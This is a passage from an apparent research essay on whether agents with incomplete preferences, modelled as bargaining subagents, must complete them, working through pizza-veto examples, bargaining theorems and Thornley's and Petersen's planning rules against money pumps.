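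So neither theorem derives a single utility function from unanimity alone. The supporting line doesn't require the committee to have complete preferences, but it gives weights for only one set of reachable policies at a time. Harsanyi's theorem gives weights that apply to every choice, but it assumes the group already has a complete ranking.

### An agreement for one set of offers

Suppose John and David come back the next evening, and the waiter now always offers to replace mushroom with anchovy but offers to replace anchovy with pepperoni only 40% of the time. They are still equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, so with both vetoes in place they again expect 2.0 and 1.5.

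If John drops his veto with probability p and David drops his with probability q, their expected utilities are now

David: 2.0 + p − 0.2q  
John: 1.5 − 0.5p + 0.4q

John can no longer afford to drop his veto for certain. Even if David always accepted pepperoni in return, John would expect only 1.4. This time David drops his veto for certain and John drops his with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The weights are reversed too, with 1/3 for David and 2/3 for John:

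| Topping | First evening (2 × David + John) | Second evening (David + 2 × John) |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 5 |
| Anchovy | 7 | 5 |
| Pepperoni | 7 | 8 |

On each evening, one of the two trades would happen too often if nobody vetoed it, so the pair have to veto it some of the time. The utility function that fits their agreement assigns equal utility to the two options in that trade, which are anchovy and pepperoni on the first evening and anchovy and mushroom on the second.

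If the two men had adopted the first evening's utility function permanently, they would accept every offer of anchovy for mushroom on the second evening, and John would do worse than with no agreement. The first evening's lottery doesn't carry over either, since with p at 1 and q at 0.4, John would expect 1.16 on the second evening. The men had agreed to a policy only for the first evening's offers, and John had no reason to accept its utility function for any other offers.

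Wentworth and Lorell can correctly reply that John and David act on a complete ranking once the draw is over. If David must drop his veto, the ranking is pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, and if he keeps it, anchovy moves to the top. This is enough to support their claim that the committee completes its preferences by a random procedure. But the draw's probabilities depend on the offers the men expect, so if their expectations change, at least one of them may want a different draw.

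A contract that covers more kinds of offers can be simpler. Suppose John and David must sign before they learn which kind of evening it will be, and the two kinds are equally likely. If they both drop their vetoes completely, David expects 1.9 on the first kind and 2.8 on the second, for an average of 2.35. John expects 2.3 and 1.4, for an average of 1.85. Both do better than the default, so they would now both accept the ranking of pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom without a lottery. They would accept it as long as each kind of evening has a probability of at least one in nine.

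This example favors the argument for completion, because it suggests that the subagents of an agent facing a wide enough mixture of offers might agree on one ranking at the outset, since each subagent's losses in some situations are made up in others. *A fungibility theorem*, the post that contains the proof, goes further and advises a single agent with several values to maximise the expected value of a weighted sum of them. If the agent chooses one efficient policy for everything it will ever face, one set of weights does fit the whole policy. But the weights depend on what the agent expects to face. An offer to which the agent assigned zero probability when it chose the policy had no influence on them, and a subagent that would lose by accepting that offer never agreed to accept it.

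### Why the agreement has to bind

John and David apply the unanimity test before any chance events have taken place, which economists call an ex ante comparison. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* states the principle behind it for moral evaluation, comparing prospects by how good they are for each person before anyone knows the outcome. A lottery can pass such a test even when none of its possible results would pass on its own. The pizza lottery is an example, since once the men make the draw, the loser expects less than he would under the default.

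Suppose nothing holds the loser to the contract. If John loses, he takes his veto back and returns to 1.5. If David loses, he takes his veto back and returns to at least 2.0, whether or not John then does the same. Since each can foresee that the other would do this, the contract is worthless to both unless it can be enforced.

Delaying the draw doesn't remove the temptation. David could wait and draw lots only when the waiter offers pepperoni, which would leave all the expected utilities unchanged. But suppose the waiter brings mushroom. John can use his veto to have mushroom, which is worth 2 to him. If he honors the contract, he has a 40% chance of having to take anchovy, so his expected utility is only 1.6. In return for that risk, he was promised David's help when the waiter brings anchovy, but this time the waiter brought mushroom. If the waiter brings anchovy instead, David has the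 same reason to back out when the draw goes against him.

Before the pizza arrives, the choice between honoring the contract and ignoring it looks like this, with David's expected utility first in each cell:

| | David honors it | David keeps his veto |
|---|---|---|
| John honors it | 2.2, 1.7 | 2.4, 1.3 |
| John keeps his veto | 1.8, 1.9 | 2.0, 1.5 |

David and John each gain 0.2 by keeping his veto, whatever the other does. But if both keep their vetoes, both do worse than if they had honored the contract, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Two people who trust each other, or who can take a broken contract to court, may escape it, but the promise of mutual gain isn't enough by itself to make them honor the contract.

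The status-quo rule might make the contract binding if the signed contract counted as part of what the committee already has. Going back to the old vetoes would then need everyone's consent, and the winner of the draw would refuse. John would lose 0.8 by going back if David must drop his veto, and David would lose 0.4 if he keeps it. So the veto rule can protect a contract as firmly as it protected the original pizza, provided that no member can take back a veto without the others' permission. That condition is part of what needs explaining, since the vetoes originally belonged to the individual members.

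Critch and Russell avoid the problem by building the commitment into their setting. Their two parties choose a policy before the agent exists, the agent then carries it out, and neither party can withdraw.

### Does the agent contain any bargainers?

The argument so far assumes subagents like John and David, who can sign, cheat and lose, but an agent with preference gaps may have no such parts. Sami Petersen made this objection in the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), a post that proves several results about how agents with gaps can avoid dominated plans. Petersen pointed out that these results do not rely on subagents. Combining several agents into a group may be one way to get incomplete preferences, but it is different from building a single agent whose preferences have gaps.

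The objection is sound against a common shortcut, which is to infer that an agent has an incentive to sign contracts, as real committees do, merely because we can represent it as a committee.

Wentworth replied that if the subagents representing a set of preferences would trade with one another to imitate more complete preferences, an agent without subagents but with the same preferences should commit itself to act in the same way. He added that he had never worked through the mathematics. Petersen asked for an example in which the agent itself, and not its negotiating subagents, strictly prefers the commitment to what it would otherwise have done.

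Another commenter argued that bargainers are unnecessary, because a single agent can notice that its preferences split into several completions and "deliberately trade particular completions of them against each other", gaining resources without making any completion worse off. The agent would do on its own what the committee does by negotiation, and for the same reason.

The waiter example supports the commenter if the agent's default is to apply the status-quo rule to each offer separately. A single agent with both men's utility functions would prefer the new lottery over toppings to the old one, since the contract with q at 0.4 only shifts some probability from mushroom to pepperoni. This requires no bargaining, because the agent prefers exactly those changes that pass the unanimity test.

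This does not fully answer Petersen's challenge, because his agent compares whole plans and avoids dominated ones from the beginning, rather than applying the status-quo rule to each offer. If its default is already efficient, no commitment can pass the test, whether we describe the agent as a single agent or as a committee of subagents. The commenter replied that the only reason such an agent cannot gain by committing itself is that its planning already achieves what the trade between completions would. The remaining disagreement is about how the agent chooses when it has made no commitment, and whether this kind of planning leaves its gaps open, rather than about whether the subagents are real.

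Whether the subagents are real still matters in two other ways. First, real traders have to agree on a value of q, and David will argue for 0.2 while John argues for 0.8. A single agent has a preference gap between any two values in that range, so it can pick one arbitrarily. Second, real traders need a binding contract, because if David loses the draw, he has a reason to break it. A single agent has a preference gap between carrying on and going back, because its utility functions disagree about which is better. Maximality permits it to go back, so it needs to be steady, but it has no reason to go back and so no part of it has to be restrained.

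Another difficulty is deciding which subagents belong on the committee. Petersen used a representation theorem from the philosopher Richard Bradley that includes a subagent for every coherent completion of the agent's preferences. In his example, the agent's shutdown button stays unpressed in two futures, and the agent prefers the one that yields more coins. It has no preference between either of these and a third future in which someone presses the button. Five subagents then represent the agent, one for each way of placing the third future in the ranking, including ties. Wentworth thought this was more subagents than necessary, since two are enough to determine which options the agent prefers.

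Suppose that, besides David and John, the committee includes every utility function that ranks pepperoni above mushroom, wherever it places anchovy and by however wide a margin. This larger committee has the same preferences between pizzas as the original, but it accepts different lotteries. Some members will want anchovy a thousand times more than anything else, and others will dread it as much. If a contract raises the probability of anchovy even slightly, the members who dread it refuse, and if it lowers that probability, the members who want it refuse. With John's veto gone for certain, the only value of q that passes is 0.4, which leaves the probability of anchovy unchanged. John and David could both accept any q from 0.2 to 0.8 only because neither of them felt very strongly about anchovy.

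## Obstacles to an agreement that would benefit every subagent

In the waiter example, a committee accepts a contract in which John drops his veto for certain and David drops his with a probability q between 0.2 and 0.8. That range is based on the assumption that the two men expect the same offers and know each other's tastes. They must also agree on one value of q.

### Different forecasts

Suppose David thinks there is only a 0.05 chance that the waiter will offer anchovy for mushroom, while John still thinks it is 0.4. David then thinks John is giving up a veto he would rarely have used. David now expects 2.05 − 0.5q from the contract, so he accepts a q of at most 0.1, but John still needs at least 0.2. Making John's promise less than certain doesn't help, because it lowers both limits in the same proportion.

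In general, David accepts a q of up to twice his own estimate of that offer, and John needs at least half of his. They can agree unless John's estimate is more than four times David's. A deal is easier when David's estimate is the higher one. If David's estimate were 0.4 and John's were 0.05, they could agree on anything from 0.025 to 0.8, because David would value John's promise highly and John would expect to give up little by making it.

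*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that differing beliefs may leave no probabilities that suit both men, but suggests that bets or insurance could rescue the argument. Critch and Russell had already worked out what an efficient agreement looks like when the parties' beliefs differ. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

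If the robot always halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If they instead tell it to give Alice everything when the cake is red and Bob everything when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this arrangement, which is a bet on the color.

A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot halves every cake. If her weight is above two thirds, she gets every cake, and if it is below one third, Bob does. At exactly two thirds, the robot is indifferent between halving a cake and giving it all to Alice, and at exactly one third, it is indifferent between halving it and giving it all to Bob. At no weight does it give whole cakes to Alice on some occasions and to Bob on others.

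Critch and Russell prove that an efficient policy must change the weights as evidence comes in. The robot multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that the person had assigned to what the robot has seen. It also uses each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action will serve that person. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, the scores are as follows, with the weights rescaled to add up to 1:

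| Division | Fixed equal weights | After seeing red | After seeing green |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 15 | 27 | 3 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 15 | 3 | 27 |

After one red cake, Alice's weight is nine times Bob's. If they had made equally confident forecasts about a second cake, independent of the first, and Alice had been right again, her weight would be 81 times his. Someone who keeps predicting badly can end up with almost no influence.

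So subagents with different beliefs can still agree on a form of completion. After each observation, the robot has a complete ranking of the ways to divide a cake, but another observation may change that ranking. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the weights on their utilities stay fixed. Critch and Russell show that the whole policy is also optimal for an imaginary agent that is unsure whether it lives in Alice's world, where only her utility counts, or in Bob's, where only his does. This agent maximizes a single utility function, but that function depends on whose world it is in as well as on who gets the cake.

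The result requires Alice and Bob to know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and to have different starting beliefs, not just different information. *Rationalizable Trade* (Morris and Skiadas, 2000) describes an older theorem about two risk-neutral people who start from the same beliefs and then learn different things. If something is worth the same to both of them once the facts are known, they will trade it only if they expect to gain nothing. Each takes the other's willingness to trade as a sign of what the other knows.

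The problem may not arise for a single agent. The representations of Aumann and of Dubra and colleagues use several utility functions but only one probability distribution, so every subagent expects the same offers. Bewley's agent has several probability distributions but only one utility function. Bets between subagents make sense only if the agent has several of both, with each utility function tied to its own probability distribution.

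### What subagents could hide from one another

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves a well-known theorem about bargainers who can't see each other's preferences. A seller has one indivisible object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to him but knows only a range and a probability distribution for the other's value. The two values are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap.

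Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidizes the trade or someone takes part expecting to lose. This is because each party can gain by misrepresenting how much the object is worth to him. A seller who asks for more than that will lose some sales but get a better price on the others.

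Suppose a buyer's and a seller's values for an object are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite discuss, a seller who values the object at $40 asks for about $52, and a buyer who values it at $60 offers about $48. They don't trade, although both would have gained at $50. Trade happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25, and no other procedure without a subsidy gives higher total gains on average. To make every worthwhile sale happen, an outsider would have to contribute about $16.67 per pair, which equals the average gain per pair from all those sales.

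Bargainers with private information can still gain from trade under the theorem. In this example, they get 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%, because the sales they miss are the least valuable ones. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that the loss is at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's. The theorem also assumes that utility rises linearly with money. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) drops this assumption and finds that fully efficient trade is then generally possible if the parties' utility functions don't respond too strongly to their private information.

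The contract with q at 0.4 leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged, so it benefits both John and David however strongly they feel about anchovy. David might pretend that anchovy is worth 6 to him instead of 3, which would lower the highest q he appears able to accept from 0.8 to 0.5, but no exaggeration can lower it below 0.4. Similarly, John can't raise the lowest q he appears able to accept above 0.4 by exaggerating his dislike of anchovy. To agree on 0.4, they only need to know how often each offer comes and that both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They can therefore agree on the contract without knowing how strongly the other feels about anchovy, though hiding those feelings may affect who gets more of the gain.

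The theorem would apply to a mind with separate parts that could observe their own values, misreport them and benefit from doing so. Traders in a market can do this, but an agent with preference gaps need not have any such parts. If its subagents are just columns in a table that the agent consults, they can't keep secrets or gain by lying. The agent may not know its own tastes well, but this is ordinary uncertainty, which no subagent has an incentive to make worse.

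### Trades that never come

Now suppose the waiter never offers anchovy for mushroom, and both men know it. Their expected utilities under the contract become:

David: 2.0 − 0.5q  
John: 1.5 + q

John's promise no longer affects anything, so David loses if q is above zero. No contract about vetoes can benefit both of them. An irreversible trade causes the same difficulty, since a trade is irreversible if no one will offer to reverse it.

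In a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's post, a reader described two men, John and David, slowly dying on a desert island. A boat may come that can save only one of them, and neither will agree that the other should be saved. The reader expected bargaining to break down and one man to kill the other.

Another commenter thought the example had little to do with strongly incomplete preferences. In reply, the authors kept a weaker version of their argument for cases in which some trades have no chance of being offered. We can still complete the agent's preferences by adding a preference about a trade that will never be offered, and the agent will be indifferent between the completed preferences and its original ones.

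The answer is right about some completions. In the waiter example, the pair could rank anchovy first, pepperoni second and mushroom third. They would then be willing to trade mushroom for anchovy, but nobody would offer that trade, and they would still refuse to trade anchovy for pepperoni. David would still expect 2.0 and John 1.5, so both would be indifferent to the change and have no reason to make it. John also has some reason for caution, because if they were wrong about the waiter, the new ranking would commit him to accepting anchovy. The pair would reject a ranking of pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom, because it would lower David's expectation by 0.5.

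If the missing offer has even a small chance of coming, some contract will benefit both men, but the benefit shrinks with the chance. If the chance is 0.01, the contract that leaves the frequency of anchovy unchanged gives each man only 0.005. There may therefore be no reason for completion if a trade is never offered, and too weak a reason to matter if it is rarely offered.

The desert island case poses a different problem. If both men will die unless they agree, they should both welcome a coin toss, which gives each of them an even chance of the place. But once the coin has landed, the loser has every reason to fight. And if they could fight instead of tossing the coin, and each man thinks he has a 70% chance of winning, they may not agree to the toss at all.

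### Choosing one deal

When several contracts would benefit both men, as in the original waiter example, they still have to agree on one. If neither accepts the other's choice, they keep their vetoes and are both worse off than they would be under any of those contracts.

Soares suggests a possible rule in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. When two people divide a gain, a natural fair point gives each a utility halfway between those of his best and worst deals. Rescaling either man's utilities doesn't move this point. For the contracts that both men accept, the rule sets q at 0.5, which gives David 2.15 and John 1.8.

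But leaving the frequency of anchovy unchanged is also a natural rule, and it sets q at 0.4. David prefers this rule because it gives him an expected utility of 2.2, while John prefers Soares's. So they can disagree about which rule is fair even when they accept that they need one. Soares's rule also gives David a reason to lie. If he convinces John that anchovy is worth 6 to him, the halfway point moves to 0.35 and David's true expected utility rises to 2.225.

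The gain remains despite these obstacles, and a single agent without real bargainers can simply pick a value. But if real bargainers fail to agree, the preference gaps remain. The gaps can also remain because negotiating is too costly. If drafting a contract for one evening's pizza costs each man more than 0.2, they will rationally do without it. The cost matters less if one contract covers a hundred evenings, unless the offers keep changing and the men have to renegotiate. *Why Not Subagents?* proposes that a third party could arrange such contracts for a share of the gains, but that share must leave some of the gains for John and David.

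The men may also care how they reach a deal. Another commenter asked what happens if subagents dislike negotiating or using random draws. Suppose having his dinner chosen by a random draw lowers David's expected utility by 0.25. He then accepts a q of at most 0.3, so the acceptable range shrinks from 0.2–0.8 to 0.2–0.3. If the draw lowers his expected utility by more than 0.3, no contract is acceptable to both men, since every otherwise acceptable contract for this evening uses a draw, and the pair prefer to keep their gaps. This objection would be weaker for a contract that covered a wide enough mixture of evenings, which might not need a draw.

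### How much a capable agent could overcome

Those who expect agents to complete their preferences can reply that capable agents will find ways to reduce such obstacles. Soares says that traders would fight to set up side channels for paying each other. Suppose John and David each value a dollar at one unit of utility. If David drops his veto and John keeps his, David loses 0.5 and John gains 1.0. John could pay David 75 cents to drop his veto, and each would be 0.25 better off.

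Neither figure depends on the chance that the waiter will offer anchovy for mushroom, so the payment works even if the men disagree about how likely that offer is, or if it never comes. The payment also gives the pair a complete ranking of the toppings, with pepperoni first, mushroom second and anchovy last.

Merging is another option. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares the choice two AI systems face with the one two companies face. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things that the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems but then have to keep their managers and employees working in the owners' interests. Two AIs could instead build a third one to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, and hand over all their information and assets to it. They would only have to check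 its design once, while building it. Dai thought that a whole society of AIs might merge into one for this reason.

Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves to share one utility function. They might need a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so, and once only two groups were left, there might be no third party. Dai's merged AI also has a drawback when the original AIs' beliefs differ, because it averages their beliefs as well as their utilities. With equal weights, it would halve Alice and Bob's cake and give each 20, while the bet would have given each 27 by their own estimates.

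*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* questions whether real AI systems could do any of this easily. They may have no explicit utility functions to average, and reading each other's code might tell them little, just as people can't settle their disputes by looking at each other's brain scans. This is a good objection to assuming that separate AIs will merge easily. It applies less to a single agent that can already consult all its own utility functions, since it doesn't have to check another agent's code.

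But a single agent can't use side payments either. John can pay David because they have separate wallets, but a single agent's utility functions have no separate money to exchange. If the waiter never offers anchovy for mushroom, a single agent with both men's utility functions cannot improve on its default, however capable it is.

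## How planning ahead can remove the reason to complete preferences

In the improved-A sequence, an agent that follows the status-quo rule misses A+ because it answers the first offer without considering the second. It could solve this by completing its preferences or by considering both offers before answering either. Thornley suggested the second solution in reply to Wentworth and Lorell, and Petersen later proved several theorems about agents that plan this way. If they are right, an agent can avoid dominated plans without completing its preferences.

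### The Caprice Rule

Thornley's agent compares whole sequences of trades by their outcomes. It rules out a sequence if another available sequence has an outcome that at least one of the agent's utility functions ranks higher and none ranks lower. It then picks arbitrarily from the remaining sequences. Thornley calls this the Caprice Rule, after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson for agents with several probability functions.

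| Sequence | Possible results | Ruled out | Still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for B, then B for A+ | A, B, A+ | A, because A+ is better | B, A+ |
| A for B, then B for A− | A, B, A− | A−, because A is better | A, B |

In each row, the agent has a preference gap between the two results it may still choose. If someone improved one of them by a few cents, the agent could still choose either, so its gaps are intact.

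The rule implies Thornley's policy of never settling for anything worse than an option the agent has turned down, which protects the agent in the worsened-A sequence. It also implies a forward-looking policy of never settling for anything worse than an option the agent will be able to get later, which protects the agent in the improved-A sequence.

The ten-cent cycle fails against this agent too, because the agent could keep both A and the ten cents by doing nothing. Bales and colleagues, who described the cycle, left open whether any decision theory for agents with gaps could avoid such losses, though they suggested in a note that making plans and sticking to them might help.

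### Petersen's results

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a more exact rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent identifies the acceptable plans among those still open to it, then rules out any that are worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. In the worsened-A sequence, an agent that has swapped A for B finds both B and A− acceptable. But A− is worse than A, which was available earlier, so the agent keeps B.

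To find the acceptable plans, the agent drops every result it likes less than another available one. It then drops any result it considers exactly as good as one it has dropped. This second step matters only if its preferences are not transitive. Suppose it prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and C, but has no preference between C and A+. Under ordinary maximality, it could choose C, but Petersen's agent drops C along with A.

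Petersen doesn't assume transitivity, only that no circle of preferences and indifferences contains a strict preference. This condition, called Suzumura consistency after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, holds exactly when the preferences have at least one completion. The theorems then cover several kinds of agent:

| How the agent chooses | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted: compares only the options in front of it | Its preferences never force it into a sure loss, but it may still drift into one | No uncertainty |
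| Naive: picks a plan from where it stands and reconsiders at every step | With Dynamic Strong Maximality, it never follows a dominated plan | No uncertainty, or chances that don't depend on what it plans to do afterwards |
| Sophisticated: predicts its own later choices and works backwards | With Dynamic Strong Maximality, it never follows a dominated plan | With or without uncertainty, and with no such limit on the chances |
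| Resolute: picks a plan at the start and carries it out | It never follows a plan that was dominated at the start | With or without uncertainty |

The limit on the naive agent's chances does not apply when someone predicts what the agent will do and arranges the prizes accordingly. Petersen points out that the same exception is needed for naive agents with complete preferences.

Working backwards normally requires a single best choice at each later point, but a gap may leave the sophisticated agent with several. Petersen borrows a solution from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which the agent solves the whole problem once for each choice it might make at the gap, then compares the solutions. In the worsened-A sequence, if the agent assumes that it would later take A−, it should keep A now. If it assumes that it would later keep B, it may choose A or B. Neither assumption leads it to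 A−. Dynamic Strong Maximality corrects a problem that remains in more complicated cases. If the agent uses only the test of acceptability, Rabinowicz's method can still lead to a dominated plan, because that test compares the options at one point and leaves out those available earlier.

Petersen gives no separate proof for the resolute agent, because an agent that chooses an undominated plan and carries it out has, by definition, not followed a dominated one. The other proofs assume a finite number of plans, and those about uncertainty also assume the agent has a single probability distribution. The agent must also know which choices and chance events may lie ahead.

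### Is it rational to keep to a plan?

Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that resolute choice is irrational, because your preference between two options should not depend on past events. If you would be willing to take either B or A− when first offered them, it is hard to see why having once given up A should rule out A−, since you can't get A back in either case. Petersen's rule faces the same objection even when the agent reconsiders at every step, because the agent must remember that it once had A.

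Thornley replies that resoluteness requires much less of an agent with gaps than of one with circular preferences. Omohundro's traveler, who circles from Memphis to Chicago to New York and back, might resolve to stop in New York. But once there, she would rather pay the fare to Memphis than stay, so sticking to her plan means acting against her own preference. An agent with a gap between B and A− never has to do this, because it prefers neither option and its plan only settles which one it chooses.

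This answers the charge that resolute agents choose what they like less, but the agent's choice between B and A− still depends on its history. Whether this is irrational under Gustafsson's premise depends on whether always choosing B after giving up A counts as preferring B. If it does, the plan has changed the agent's preferences, and some critics conclude that such planning is a way of completing them.

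Thornley also replies that the premise matters little for an artificial agent. Its designers need to know only whether resolute choice is possible, and it plainly is, since anyone can make a plan and stick to it. If we can train an agent to stick to its plans, money pumps give it no reason to complete its preferences in advance. This is a good reply for engineering purposes, though the proposal then depends on training agents to be reliably resolute. It doesn't settle whether an ideally rational agent could have preference gaps.

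### Agents that do not see the trades coming

Thornley argues that missed gains won't lead an agent to complete its preferences, whether or not it foresees the trades. An agent that foresees them can plan for them and doesn't need completion. An agent that doesn't foresee them will keep A without knowing that it could have had A+, so the loss gives it no reason to change. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that, unknown to you, would have won.

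Petersen considers an agent that thinks the first trade leads only to B and discovers the offer of A+ too late. It will regret keeping A. But an agent with complete preferences that was exactly indifferent between A and B might also keep A, and would then have the same regret. Both agents made the mistake because they didn't know about the later offer, so any lesson they draw from it should be to find out more before choosing.

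A commenter pointed out that the same reasoning would excuse circular preferences. A short-sighted agent that pays a little for each trip around the circle gets what it prefers at every step, so it also has no reason to change. The commenter inferred that we expect advanced agents to avoid such circles because something outside them, such as a training process, penalizes their losses. This is a fair point about short-sighted agents, so the dilemma can't show that gaps are safer for them than circular preferences. But when agents can plan ahead, one with circular preferences must act against a preference, while one with gaps need not.

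In a footnote to *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) disagrees with Thornley's conclusion. He suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how advanced AI will behave. He does not develop this view, so it is not a rebuttal of Thornley.

### A far-sighted designer and a short-sighted agent

The dilemma leaves out a case that Wentworth and Lorell raise, in which a designer who can see ahead chooses the preferences of an agent that can't. Thornley grants that such a designer may sometimes have reason to complete the agent's preferences, but argues the benefit is less general than they suggest.

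In his example, the agent will face one of two sequences, and both begin with a choice between A and B. In the A+ sequence, taking B leads to an offer of A+. In the B+ sequence, taking A leads to an offer of B+. The agent therefore gets a dominated result if it takes A in the A+ sequence or B in the B+ sequence. Suppose the sequences are equally likely and the agent takes A with probability p. Its chance of a dominated result is

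0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

The designer can make the agent always take A or always take B, but the chance of a dominated result stays at 0.5 whatever p is. If the A+ sequence instead has a probability of 0.6, the chance becomes

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The designer can now lower the chance by making the agent always take B, but only to 0.4. To lower it further, the designer has to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can follow the Caprice Rule and keep its preference gaps.

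The example relies on the agent taking A equally often in both sequences. Suppose instead that it follows the status-quo rule and starts with A in the A+ sequence but with B in the B+ sequence. It always keeps what it has, so it always gets a dominated result. If the designer ranks B between A and A+, the agent will trade up to A+ in the A+ sequence and still keep B in the B+ sequence. This is an improvement under every utility function, and the chance of a dominated result falls from 1 to 0.5. So Wentworth and Lorell are right that a designer can sometimes help a short-sighted agent by completing its preferences, even when the two sequences are equally likely.

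Thornley also warns that reducing the chance of a dominated result is not always worth it, and shows this with an agent whose preferences are already complete. The agent values A+ at 11, A at 10 and A− at 0. It has A, and someone offers it A−. If it accepts, it will get an offer of A+ with probability 0.6 and no further offer with probability 0.4. Always accepting leads to a dominated result 40% of the time, compared with 60% for always refusing. But accepting has an expected utility of 6.6, and refusing has one of 10.

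If A− were worth 9 instead, accepting would be better, with an expected utility of 10.2, but a short-sighted agent would refuse, so the designer would want to bind even an agent with no preference gaps. Thornley concludes that Wentworth and Lorell's result is more about the value of binding short-sighted agents than about incomplete preferences.

### Trades that may never come

Wentworth's main reply is that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. When the waiter offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom pizza, they don't know whether he will offer pepperoni afterwards. Wentworth suspected that Thornley's small examples hid this problem because they implicitly gave most possible trades zero probability.

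Thornley extends the Caprice Rule by having the agent compare lotteries instead of guaranteed outcomes. The agent predicts what it would choose at each later point, works out the chance of ending with each option, and never chooses a lottery if it prefers another available one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that trading A for B will lead to an offer of A+, which the agent would accept with probability p. The trade is then a lottery that gives A+ with probability 0.5p and otherwise B. If the agent prefers this lottery to A, or A to this lottery, it chooses the one it prefers. If it has a preference gap between them, it may choose either, and neither choice is a dominated plan.

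We can apply this to John and David. They have mushroom, and if they accept anchovy, there is a chance c that the waiter will offer pepperoni, which they would take. Their expected utilities from accepting are:

David: 3 − c  
John: 1 + 2c

Keeping mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John. David always does better by accepting, while John does better only if c is above 0.5. The rule therefore requires the pair to accept if c is at least 0.5, since at exactly 0.5 David gains and John loses nothing. If c is below 0.5, the pair has a preference gap between accepting and refusing, and the rule permits either.

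Suppose c is 0.4 and they refuse. A commenter objected that this is still a mistake, for the following reason:

| | Waiter would offer pepperoni | Waiter would not offer pepperoni |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anchovy | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
| Keep mushroom | Mushroom | Mushroom |

If the waiter would offer pepperoni, accepting gives the pair something they prefer. If he would not, they have no preference between the results. Either way, they will not prefer having kept mushroom, and if they do keep it, they may well regret it.

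### Treating gaps as ties

The objection depends on how an agent should compare lotteries when it has preference gaps between some of their results. The discussion between Thornley and the commenter produced two definitions. A state here is one way all the chance events could turn out.

- Lottery X statewise dominates lottery Y if the agent likes X's result at least as well as Y's in every state and prefers it in at least one.
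- Lottery X statewise pseudodominates lottery Y if the agent does not prefer Y's result in any state and prefers X's in at least one.

Pseudodominance treats a preference gap as a tie. Accepting anchovy pseudodominates keeping mushroom but does not dominate it, because dominance would require the pair to like anchovy at least as much as mushroom, and they don't. Thornley expects capable agents to prefer any lottery that dominates another, but sees no reason for them to prefer every lottery that pseudodominates another.

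The commenter's argument for completing preferences in advance needs the stronger principle, which requires the agent to prefer whatever pseudodominates. The commenter imagined letting the agent pay a small fee at the start to adopt a ranking that would make it always accept the first trade. They first said that adopting the ranking would dominate keeping the gap, but then conceded that it would only pseudodominate. The difference matters because, with c at 0.4, John's expected utility is 1.8 if the pair always accept and 2 if they keep mushroom, so the committee has no reason to pay.

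The commenter then tried to repair the argument with Wentworth and Lorell's method of keeping the chance of one option fixed. If c is 0.4 and John and David toss a fair coin at each choice, they end with mushroom 50% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 10%. If they instead accept anchovy two times out of three and always accept pepperoni, they end with mushroom about 33% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 27%. Both men prefer the second plan, so tossing a coin at each choice is dominated.

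This is a problem for an agent that chooses at random whenever it has a preference gap. But an agent that applies the Caprice Rule to lotteries compares these two plans beforehand and rules out the worse one. The commenter eventually agreed that the rule protects an agent from money pumps and makes it pointless for the agent to modify itself.

For this to work, the agent has to include random draws among its plans. In the original waiter example, a planner that does so will find the contract with q at 0.4, or another that both men accept. Otherwise, it could keep both vetoes and miss the gain, because the two men reject every strict ranking. The agent must also plan before it knows which pizza the waiter will bring, and keep to the plan afterwards.

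### A principle that leads in circles

Thornley's main argument against the stronger principle is that it produces circular preferences. Suppose an agent has a gap between A and B that survives small improvements and worsenings of either. Consider these four options:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B for certain | B | B |
| Lottery 1 | B− | A+ |
| A for certain | A | A |
| Lottery 2 | A− | B+ |

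Each option pseudodominates the one below it, and Lottery 2 pseudodominates getting B for certain. For example, B pseudodominates Lottery 1 because B is better than B− in state 1, and the agent has a gap between B and A+ in state 2. An agent that always preferred the pseudodominant option would therefore prefer B to Lottery 1, Lottery 1 to A, A to Lottery 2, and Lottery 2 to B.

The commenter suspected that Thornley had created the circle by matching up the states differently for each comparison. Thornley denied it, and the table shows that he was right, since all four comparisons use the same two states. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give a shorter example with three equally likely states:

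| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

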